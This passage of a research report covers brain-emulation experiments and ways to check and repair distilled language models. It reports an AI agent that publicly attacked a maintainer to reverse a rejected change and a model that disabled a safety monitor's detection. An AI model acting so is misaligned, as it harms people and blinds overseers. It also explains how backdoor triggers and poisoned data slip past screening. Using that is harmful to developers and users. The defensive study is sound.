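Two days later, Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described something more modest. The team had joined a published model of the fly's brain to a published virtual body. The walking came from controllers trained to imitate real flies. These controllers made the fly turn, speed up or groom in response to a few of the brain model's output neurons, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected them. The model's visual neurons were active but had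 little effect on what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing. The account does not mention the 91 per cent figure, and it warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, told The Transmitter that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*).

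Bing Wen Brunton and her team responded with a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained another network to translate between them. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so walking is poor evidence that a trained model contains the right brain. The paper's reviewers wanted the team to repeat the test with a random network, and one pointed out that the worm's circuits produce their own rhythms, which may have helped. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the fly's connectome as the design of a controller and then trains that controller.

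A later experiment avoided training altogether. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a model of 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, with settings taken unchanged from earlier work. They put it in a virtual body and counted how many of 32 odour sources it reached:

| Version | Sources reached, on average |
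|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Same number and type of connections per neuron, shuffled partners | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 |

The shuffled version is the control that the sphinx lacked, and it shows that the measured wiring matters. But a rule written by the team chose which way to turn, by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network supplied only one number, for how attractive the odour was. When the team fixed this number near its normal value in a smaller test with three sources, flies with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 of them, and flies without a mushroom body reached all three. The wiring therefore supplied the attraction to the odour but not all of the skill of finding it.

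Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, with criteria written in advance. Seven passed. One that links an escape neuron to a muscle neuron failed because part of the connection is electrical and the connectome records only chemical synapses. It worked once the team added the missing part by hand.

The most revealing fault was in the sense of smell. In a living fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells respond to an odour. In the model, 68 per cent responded to either of two odours, and about as many kept firing with no odour. The simulated fly learned to avoid an odour when the team paired it with a signal representing punishment, but it learned this just as well when the punishment came without the odour. The team then cut the strength of one class of connection to 15 per cent, which brought the cells' activity close to a real fly's.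 After that, the simulated fly learned to avoid the odour only when the punishment was paired with it. The model had found nearly every odour source even before this correction.

### Whether a copier must understand the brain

Minnick and colleagues had to know how many cells should respond before they could correct the fly's sense of smell. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects such problems throughout the human brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he argues that anyone copying a brain would have to find out what its parts do and why.

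He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who takes the opposite view. Brains evolved to process signals reliably, so Hanson expects the physical features that carry signals to be largely separate from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears already work because engineers could identify the signals that matter. On this view, a team that can reproduce the signals of each cell can reproduce those of the whole brain.

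Byrnes's examples are cases in which the relevant features were hard to find:

- During suckling, certain neurons release oxytocin in joint bursts every few minutes. Explaining the bursts from the properties of the cells took about twenty years, although researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain.
- An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting a new food learns to avoid it. The mechanism seems to involve chemical changes in neurons that last three to eight hours, so a laboratory that tested those neurons for only a few seconds would miss it.
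- Some synapses in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three uses its usual input branches to send signals.
- A group of about thirty neurons controls part of a lobster's stomach. Researchers have its wiring diagram and decades of recordings, but still can't fully explain how it works.

His other examples are the failure to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour, information that neurons store through gene activity, daily changes in cells that are not neurons, and receptors that can alter a cell in almost any way over almost any timescale. Any one of these might be unimportant for a useful copy. Byrnes's main point is that when a simulation doesn't work, someone who doesn't know what its parts are for won't know what to measure next. Knowing what a part is for would let them judge whether leaving it out matters and look for a simpler substitute.

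He also questions whether understanding the brain would take longer than copying it. If the brain has as many odd kinds of component as it has working circuits, describing every component would be no faster than understanding the circuits.

Sandberg and Bostrom had already conceded that a team would need some functional understanding to recognise relevant data and test its models, though far less than a full theory of the mind. The worm is also weaker evidence than it seems. Byrnes notes that davidad, the researcher behind the 2023 plan, had worked on worm emulation and was still hopeful about emulating human brains. Schons adds that the worm projects have had little funding.

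A commenter on Byrnes's post described a way to avoid the neuroscience, which their group at an emulation workshop called "Lo-Fi Uploading". The group proposed surrounding a mouse with cameras and sensors, then training a network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. Scans could later help predict the network's weights. This might produce a convincing virtual mouse, but it is distillation with an animal as the teacher, so the copy's behavior could still have different causes from the real mouse's.

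Another commenter thought that understanding each piece, but not the whole, should be enough. An experiment on a computer chip supports this view for systems with simple parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, traced its wiring and built a simulation that could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

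Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip using methods neuroscientists use on brains. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some that stopped only one of the three games. Each of these did a small general job, such as part of an addition, though a neuroscientist might have called one the "*Donkey Kong* transistor". They also analysed the wiring and looked for patterns in the chip's activity. They found plenty of structure, but nothing like an engineer's explanation of how the chip processes information, even though they could record every transistor perfectly.

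The chip shows that people can make an exact working copy without being able to explain how it works, and that having the copy doesn't give them an explanation. But engineers designed every transistor to follow a simple rule. Byrnes's examples suggest that neurons follow many rules, some of them unknown, and the fly model went wrong at such points. On present evidence, someone copying a brain probably wouldn't need a theory of the whole brain, but would need to know what many of its circuits normally do.

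### Would a good person's copy be good?

The main safety argument for emulation is that a copy of a decent person would start with that person's values. Unlike a behavioural clone of the careful bookkeeper, a faithful emulation would contain whatever makes her careful, even if nobody had identified it. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, held a workshop on whether emulation could arrive soon enough to make advanced AI safer, in the hope that software based directly on a human brain would share human values.

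No experiment has tested this, because nobody has emulated a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their report. The arguments below rest on analogies with living people and on failures in much simpler models.

Errors in the copy are the most immediate worry. Alcohol, hormones and lack of sleep can change a person's judgement within hours while the brain's wiring stays almost the same, so an emulation with the right connections but slightly wrong chemistry might behave like someone permanently drunk or exhausted. Errors in the learning rules would be harder to notice. The copy might pass a long interview with the original's old friends, then change over the following weeks in ways the original never would have. The uncorrected fly had a fault of this kind, which appeared only when it had to learn.

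Even a perfect copy would wake up without an ordinary body, might run much faster or slower than its family, and would depend on whoever owned the computer. A person's good record in normal life is weak evidence of how their copy would cope with such unfamiliar conditions. Developers can test a language model in thousands of threatening scenarios, but doing the same to an emulated person might be mistreatment.

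The owner could also edit the copy. Byrnes thinks a copy that nobody understands would be safer in this respect, because random changes would mostly break it. Its owners could have many fast copies of a kind and clever person work on making AI safe. If scientists understood the brain well enough to build the copy by his preferred route, others could give it ten times as many neurons, or replace its natural drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. He therefore wishes copying without understanding would work, but doubts it will.

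Copies of a person, like copies of a model, would tend to make the same mistakes, so mass duplication would multiply one person's weaknesses. This problem is distant because of the limits of present hardware. At the speed of the human-scale test, simulating one hour would take 14,000 processors five days, or 1.68 million processor-hours. That would cost about $3.4 million at an assumed $2 per processor-hour, and more realistic neurons would need more computation.

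### Partial emulations

Some critics think the research is dangerous even if a finished emulation would be safe. Researchers trying to copy a whole brain will first learn to copy parts of it, and may never get further. Suppose they work out how the cortex learns but not how the brain produces affection, guilt or fear. Other developers could use the learning method in an AI system with human-like abilities but none of the feelings that restrain most people. The critics expect this because only some of the brain's methods may be needed to make a system powerful, while making it kind might require nearly all of them.

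Shortcuts would make the problem worse. A team that can't measure some part of the brain may train an artificial network to replace it, and it is easier to train a network to perform well than to do the job the way a particular person would have. Each replacement would make the copy more capable without making it more human. The approach in "Lo-Fi Uploading" would rely on such replacements the most, since training would produce almost the whole system.

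Byrnes shares some of these fears. He expects that if scientists published the understanding needed for emulation, brain-like AI without human values would follow within a couple of years. Even so, both he and those who disagree with him about reverse engineering support mapping a human connectome, because it is the slow and expensive first step on either route.

There is little evidence yet that partial emulations are dangerous. The most complete ones are models of worms and flies, and they have not given AI developers a powerful new method. The critics reply that this is because the field is still at an early stage. Language models have advanced far faster than brain emulation, and partial emulations will add less to the danger if other kinds of AI reach human ability before anyone can emulate a mouse. In that case, full emulations would also come too late to be the safe alternative their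 supporters hope for, unless governments held back other AI in the meantime.

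## Checking and repairing a copy

A developer can collect evidence about a copy without being able to explain how it works. Finding out where the copy came from takes very little effort and shows which of the more laborious checks matter most.

### Recording where the copy came from

The record should specify the teacher, the student's base model, the training data and whether the student learned from the teacher's text, probabilities or scores. For a merge, it should list every model used and its share. It should also include a digital fingerprint of every file, because a name such as "Qwen2.5-7B" can refer to a base model or to the chat model made from it. It should include the training settings too, because the rank of a LoRA update or the random seed can determine whether a trait passes from teacher to student.

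| Entry | Lower risk | Calls for more testing |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Its developer has tested it for hidden behaviour | Its origin is unknown, or it is itself a copy |
| Base model | Different from the teacher's | Same as the teacher's |
| Data | A few thousand examples, with prompts the copier wrote | Millions of examples, or data that a stranger wrote or selected |
| Channel | Text | Probabilities for every token |

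A student that shares its teacher's base model and learned from the teacher's probabilities needs the most testing, because a refusal backdoor has passed that way without any example of it in the data. A student with a different base model that learned from a few thousand text examples needs less testing, but still some. Answers to ordinary science questions changed how students based on IBM's Granite treated harm to people. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences passed from a Google model to students based on models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba.

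A record can be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't reveal faults in a teacher that nobody has examined. Records may be most useful after someone finds a fault. If a backdoor is discovered in a teacher a year after its release, a developer with good records can list every student made from it, much as a food company uses batch numbers to recall a product.

### Screening the training data

Screening examples before training can prevent a wasted training run. A typical filter discards examples that have the wrong format, contain forbidden words or give a wrong answer to a question with a known solution. A language model used as a judge can also reject examples that contain harmful advice or praise for a particular cause.

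These filters work well on faults a reader could see. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a word-frequency check and a judge each found every example in which an attacker had inserted a nonsense trigger word. The judge also wrongly rejected 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset.

The experiments with number lists showed that a filter that works by meaning can't catch a signal that has no meaning. Suppose an ordinary teacher continues a certain list with 654 in 10 per cent of cases, and a teacher with a hidden trait does so in 11 per cent. 654 isn't a wrong answer from either teacher, and any single example fits both almost equally well. But over 10,000 examples, the expected count of 654s is 1,100 instead of 1,000, and chance rarely shifts the count by more than 60. A student trained on all 10,000 can learn the difference.

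A developer who has a clean teacher of the same kind could look for such shifts by comparing the whole dataset with one from that teacher. However, a difference in the counts doesn't show which trait caused it or which examples to remove. Masking the most revealing positions, or having another model rewrite the text, has weakened inherited attitudes to harm but hasn't reliably removed them.

Draganov and colleagues found that poisoned data can survive the data-level defences they tested. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Screening is still worth doing because it removes the obvious faults with little effort, but the trained model needs testing even when the data passes.

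### Testing the original and the copy side by side

The tester sends the same prompts to both models, with the same settings, and compares the replies one by one, because equal averages can hide many changed answers. Control models can then help show where a difference came from.

The test should include both harmful requests and situations in which the model's goal conflicts with someone's interests, because some students have inherited a teacher's attitude to harm with no consistent change in their refusals. In a real case described by Anthropic (2026), a maintainer of matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, rejected a change that an autonomous AI agent had proposed. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulated conflicts on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and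 DeepSeek. Testers can therefore use the same scenarios on a teacher and a student from different companies.

Tests also need to include reworded requests and known jailbreaks, since some merged models looked safe on fixed prompts but failed under attack. The tester should repeat the tests under several system prompts, including the one the copy will run with, because changing the prompt can make an inherited preference almost disappear.

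Even a correct misalignment rate can miss differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same rate on a widely used set of questions can misbehave in different ways. It recommends testing each model on subjects outside its training and comparing it with a control trained on harmless data. It also recommends measuring capability separately, because a model that has become less capable can give bad answers without being misaligned.

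Longer audits can find faults that single questions miss. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a person working with an AI auditing agent had identified three models trained to sabotage their work, and had not flagged either of two harmless ones. One of the sabotaging models, asked to fix a memory leak in a safety monitor, instead disabled all of the monitor's misalignment detection. Such obvious sabotage is much easier to catch than a model quietly doing slightly worse work, which Anthropic calls the main limitation of its study.

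Hidden triggers make audits less reliable. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a planted preference, a judge thought something was wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on models that showed the preference only when a trigger was present.

### How little random testing shows about triggers

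Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary prompts. The chance that at least one of n random test prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

| Random test prompts | Chance that the trigger appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A tester who uses 10,000 prompts will therefore miss the trigger about nine times in ten. A service that handles a million such prompts a day would receive it about ten times.

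The table also assumes that the copy always reacts to the trigger and that the tester always notices. If the copy reacts only 40 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing the backdoor in 10,000 prompts falls from 9.5 to 3.9 per cent.

Ten thousand tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 3 in 10,000. That is still useful evidence about common faults, but the limit is 30 times the frequency of the trigger in this example.

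An attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary users never type, such as a particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so random testing has practically no chance of hitting the right one, while the attacker, who knows it, needs only one prompt.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a trigger by trying likely ones. They can start with prompts from the copy's own training data, then add rare words and strings from that data to other prompts. They can try each word or string in different positions, since a trigger may work mainly at the end of a request. But testers can try only the triggers they think of, so it is also worth looking inside the copy.

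### Whether an explanation of the original holds for the copy

Researchers have explained a few behaviours of small language models in detail. If those explanations also held for distilled copies, developers could reuse them, along with any monitoring tools that depend on them. Two teams tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and its distilled copy DistilGPT-2, which has six.

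Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared two circuits in a teacher, GPT-2, and its student, DistilGPT-2. The first completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8 per cent of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2 per cent, worse than tossing a coin. GPT-2 selects the name with attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between positions) in layers 9 to 11, counting from zero. DistilGPT-2 does not have those layers, and none of its heads had taken on the same function. It may favour the name that appears twice, but they did not test this.

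The second circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. The student was almost as accurate as the teacher on this task, at 87.3 per cent compared with 94.0. A head in the student's layer 4 performed the same function as a head in the teacher's layer 9, and their attention patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.945. A tool that looked for this head in layer 9 would have failed on the student even though the student had kept the mechanism.

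The student's general language scores would not have shown which circuit it had lost. On simple stories its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 52 per cent higher than the teacher's, but it still wrote fluently. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's smaller number of layers. They studied only two circuits in one pair of models, which is too few to establish a rule, and they did not trace every step of the circuit that survived.

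A mechanism that survives can also become more fragile. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied how the same two models continue sequences of numbers. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one fell:

| Job of the disabled head | Fall in the teacher | Fall in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
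| Moving them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |

The student depended more on each head because fewer other heads could do the same work. It had also merged two of the teacher's components into one and dropped one that had pushed the teacher towards a wrong answer. The team found that the student also relied more on single components in two other teacher-student pairs. The gap was smaller in one of these, an 8-billion-weight Llama model and its 4-billion-weight student.

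Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic score of how similarly two models work:

score = average over matched components of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the two components' activations. I_T and I_S measure how much disabling each component harms its model, as a share of the harm from disabling that model's most important component. If S is 0.9 and I_T and I_S are 0.8 and 0.5, the pair contributes 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

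A high score doesn't show that a student works as its teacher does. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.92 on the task with the two names, although the team's own figures imply that the student preferred the wrong name on average. The score was probably high because most components have almost no influence on any one task in either model, and these components raise the score whenever their activations look alike. Even GPT-2 and an unrelated model with a different design scored 0.77 on the number task. The score may still help a developer choose between several students, as the researchers recommend.

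There is some evidence that internal rearrangement affects safety in larger models. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that students of R1 with 7 to 8 billion weights showed about the same level of bias about crime as far smaller, less aligned models. The students also settled on an answer in earlier layers. But R1's students started from base models, so they may never have learned to suppress this bias as larger chat models had.

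*Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to prevent such losses by training a student to match the teacher's circuits as well as its outputs. Its students did better than students trained on outputs alone. The copier needs the teacher's weights and must already know which circuits matter, so the method protects only the parts of a model that someone has begun to understand.

### Comparing two models to find what changed

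Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what differs, so researchers don't have to explain everything that stayed the same. It makes sense to compare a distilled student with its base model, because any difference comes from the training in between.

One tool for this is a crosscoder, a network that learns a common list of features for both models. A feature that is active mainly in the student may represent something it acquired. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) adapted the tool to the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. They tested it on ten models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, in which behaviours had been planted, including false facts, emergent misalignment and subliminally learned traits. The method reliably found the directions in the activations that caused these behaviours, and the team could use those directions to reduce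 the behaviours. It did better than similar tools but no better than the best methods of a different kind.

Some of these features may serve as warning signs. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work that compared models in this way and found features for a "misaligned persona". The activity of these features predicted emergent misalignment, and changing that activity changed the misbehaviour.

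Comparing a student with a teacher of a different design is harder because their layers and features don't correspond. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) made the first such comparison with crosscoders, and noted that model diffing had previously proved useful only for comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. Most tests also use planted faults, so the researchers know there is a fault to find. In an ordinary student, a fault would be one change among many harmless ones.

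### Reading a trait from the change in the weights

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify a student's hidden trait without running the student or seeing its training data. The team used system prompts to tell teachers to love something, such as cats, crimson or stained glass, and had each teacher write 100,000 lists of numbers. They then used LoRA to train the students on these lists. The students were copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images.

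The method, which the team calls a weight lens, takes a long list of words and finds the direction in the base model's activations that represents each one. It then measures how strongly the student's weight changes write along that direction:

s(w) = sum over m of |τ_wᵀ ΔW_m|²

Here τ_w is the direction for word w, with length 1, and ΔW_m is the change to the m-th table of weights. Suppose there is only one table, and its change has the rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0). If the direction for "owl" is (1, 0), it picks out the first row, so the score for "owl" is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If the direction for "spoon" is (0, 1), it picks out the second row, so the score for "spoon" is 0.1² = 0.01. The lens gives "owl" the higher score, which would suggest that the student's trait concerns owls.

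Each of 30 students favoured an animal or a colour, and the team searched 12,688 English words to identify it. The right word came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, a closely related word came first, "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. When the team ranked 30 possible answers for each student, the lens put the right one first for 25 students. Comparing the students' own answers with those of other models put the right one first for at most 17.

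The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no trait, so the team had to train ten neutral students and see how high each word usually scored. With those scores as a baseline, the lens separated all 54 students with a trait from the neutral ones.

The traits also affected generated images. The team used the students as the text encoder of an image generator, the part that turns a written request into numbers the generator can use. With cat students, the request "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original encoder.

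Colours hardly appeared in the images. Training seems to add roughly the same vector to every token. This can change an unspecified animal, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on the token "dress". A tester who looked only at the images would have passed the colour students, but the lens ranked the right colour first for 14 of 15.

The students mostly picked up their teacher's subject rather than its opinion of that subject. Students of a teacher that hated cats also made the generator draw more cats. In text, they named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. A tester can therefore use a word from the lens to decide which subject to investigate, but still has to find out how the student behaves.

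Most of the experiments used one model, LoRA, simple concepts and prompted teachers. The lens can search for an animal's name, but it is less clear which word would reveal a willingness to harm people to meet a deadline. The lens also requires the weights of both the student and its base model, so it can't check a model available only through a public service.

### Starting again or training further

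If the fault came from the teacher, the surest repair is to train a new student with a teacher that doesn't have it. The new student should start from the original base model, because the faulty copy's weights may keep traces of the fault that its outputs don't show. Retraining costs as much as making the first copy. It is often impossible for a model that someone else has released because, as Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, developers often don't disclose their data or methods. The new teacher may also have a fault that nobody has found.

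Training the existing copy further takes fewer resources. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, greatly improved harm avoidance in Granite students that had learned from a harm-accepting teacher, but it helped Qwen2.5 students much less. Shubham and colleagues warn that this training can also damage abilities the student learned from its teacher.

AI agents can search for a suitable training method themselves, as they did in the experiment where they corrected ten kinds of fault. Anthropic reports that the best method the agents found also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in audits with long conversations, but says the training may have harmed abilities the team didn't measure. The team did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

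### Distilling refusals back from the original

If a copy started from a model that refused harmful requests, its developer can use that model to teach the copy to refuse them. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, tested this on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They first fine-tuned each model on a mix of harmful examples and examples of a useful skill. Each model learned the skill but also came to answer about 60 per cent of harmful requests.

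The repair uses two teachers. On harmful requests, the copy learns to match the probabilities of the original model, which usually refuses. On ordinary tasks, it learns to match those of the compromised model, which has the skill. The team calls this on-policy distillation, but its published algorithm is closer to logit distillation, because it trains on stored examples and never has the copy generate text.

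Repairing a Llama-2 model that had learned to write database queries cut the attack success rate from 62.1 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of correct queries rose from 61.1 to 62.6 per cent. The repair used 1,500 examples, 250 of them harmful requests, and took about 15 minutes. With only 512 examples, the attack success rate was still 17.6 per cent.

Guo and colleagues then changed the prompt template, which is the standard text and markers around a user's message. They had repaired the model in its usual chat format, and now tested it in a minimal one:

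| Model or repair | Harmful answers, chat format | Harmful answers, minimal format | Correct queries, chat format | Correct queries, minimal format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the attack | 1.7% | 18.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Distilling refusals back | 2.4% | 19.7% | 62.6% | 59.8% |
| Correcting internal representations | 3.1% | 22.3% | 58.2% | 45.8% |
| Adding a safety vector to the weights | 6.3% | 24.1% | 60.0% | 35.1% |
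| Further training on refusals | 6.3% | 36.4% | 35.8% | 0.1% |
| Restoring some of the original weights | 30.9% | 42.3% | 58.8% | 29.7% |

A developer who tested only the chat format would have greatly overestimated the safety of all five repairs. Guo and colleagues conclude that current repairs depend on the prompt and don't last when a user changes it. But the original model had the same weakness, answering 18.6 per cent of harmful requests in the minimal format. Distilling the original's refusals into the copy almost restored the original's behaviour in both formats, and could hardly have made the copy any safer than that. The other four repairs left the copy less safe than the original in both formats.

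The format used for the repair also affects how well it works. When the team repaired the model in the minimal format and tested it in the chat format, which the attack had used, 35.6 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Using all 6,500 examples instead of 1,500 lowered this only to 26.0 per cent.

The method is better suited to repairing damaged refusals than to removing hidden traits, because on ordinary tasks the copy still learns from the compromised model's probabilities, which can carry backdoors and dispositions as well as skills. For the second teacher, the team also tried a clean model that had learned only the database skill. In a comparison using the minimal format, this raised the share of correct queries from 60.7 to 69.2 per cent, but it also raised the attack success rate from 20.1 to 25.3 per cent. The clean teacher requires an extra training run, and the repaired copy still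 starts from the compromised weights.

### A small, targeted change

Shubham and colleagues developed a repair for copies whose original training data is unavailable. It uses pairs of good and bad replies to show what should change, and a collection of general text to limit changes to everything else. In simplified form, the repair is a single step:

new weights = old weights − β (G + λI)⁻¹ g

The gradient g shows how each weight affects a loss that falls as the model favours the good replies. G measures how much a change in the weights would alter the model's predictions on the general text. β sets the step size, and λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable.

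Suppose a model has two weights, both with a gradient of 1. The first strongly affects ordinary text and has a value of 9 in G, while the second has no effect and a value of 0. If λ is 1, the step is proportional to 1/10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The repair therefore mostly changes the second weight, which ordinary text doesn't depend on.

The team tested the method on distilled GPT-2 models with 120 to 760 million weights and distilled Qwen models with 200 million to 1.2 billion. Ethical judgement scores improved by 5 to 9 per cent and truthfulness scores by 2 to 6 per cent. Perplexity rose by at most 1.56 per cent and in some cases fell.

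These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores are logarithms of odds. In the largest GPT-2 model, the truthfulness score improved from 6.29 to 5.99, where lower is better. If these are natural logarithms, a fall of 0.30 cuts the odds of favouring the bad reply by about a quarter, which is a real but small improvement. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the tests measured preferences between fixed replies rather than what the models would write.

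| Repair | What the developer needs | Reported gain | Main cost or limit | Size of models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from a clean teacher | A clean teacher, training data and the untouched base model | No direct comparison with the other repairs | A complete training run | None in a direct comparison |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse replies | Harm avoidance up from 31% to 39% (Qwen2.5) and from 28% to 66% (Granite) | May damage other abilities | 7 to 8 billion weights |
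| Distilling refusals back | The original aligned model and harmful requests | Harmful answers down from 62.1% to 2.4% | Depends on the prompt format and keeps the compromised model's other habits | 7 to 9 billion weights |
| Targeted repair | Pairs of good and bad replies, and general text | Scores up by 2% to 9% | Small gains; perplexity up by at most 1.56% | 0.12 to 1.2 billion weights |

The gains in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which repair is best. Shubham and colleagues did not compare their method directly with retraining or ordinary preference training. For now, the choice depends mostly on the fault and on what the developer still has. Distilling refusals back is a sensible first attempt when the original aligned model is available and refusals are the only known problem. If the teacher had a hidden trait or backdoor, training a new student from a clean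 teacher is safer, because the other methods can correct only the behaviour the developer knows to include in the repair data.

The repaired copy is a new model, so it needs the side-by-side tests again, whichever repair method the developer chooses. Some of the test prompts should be ones the developer didn't use in the repair, since a copy can learn to handle the repair examples without changing much on other prompts. The tests also need repeating after any later fine-tuning, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the copy's refusals.
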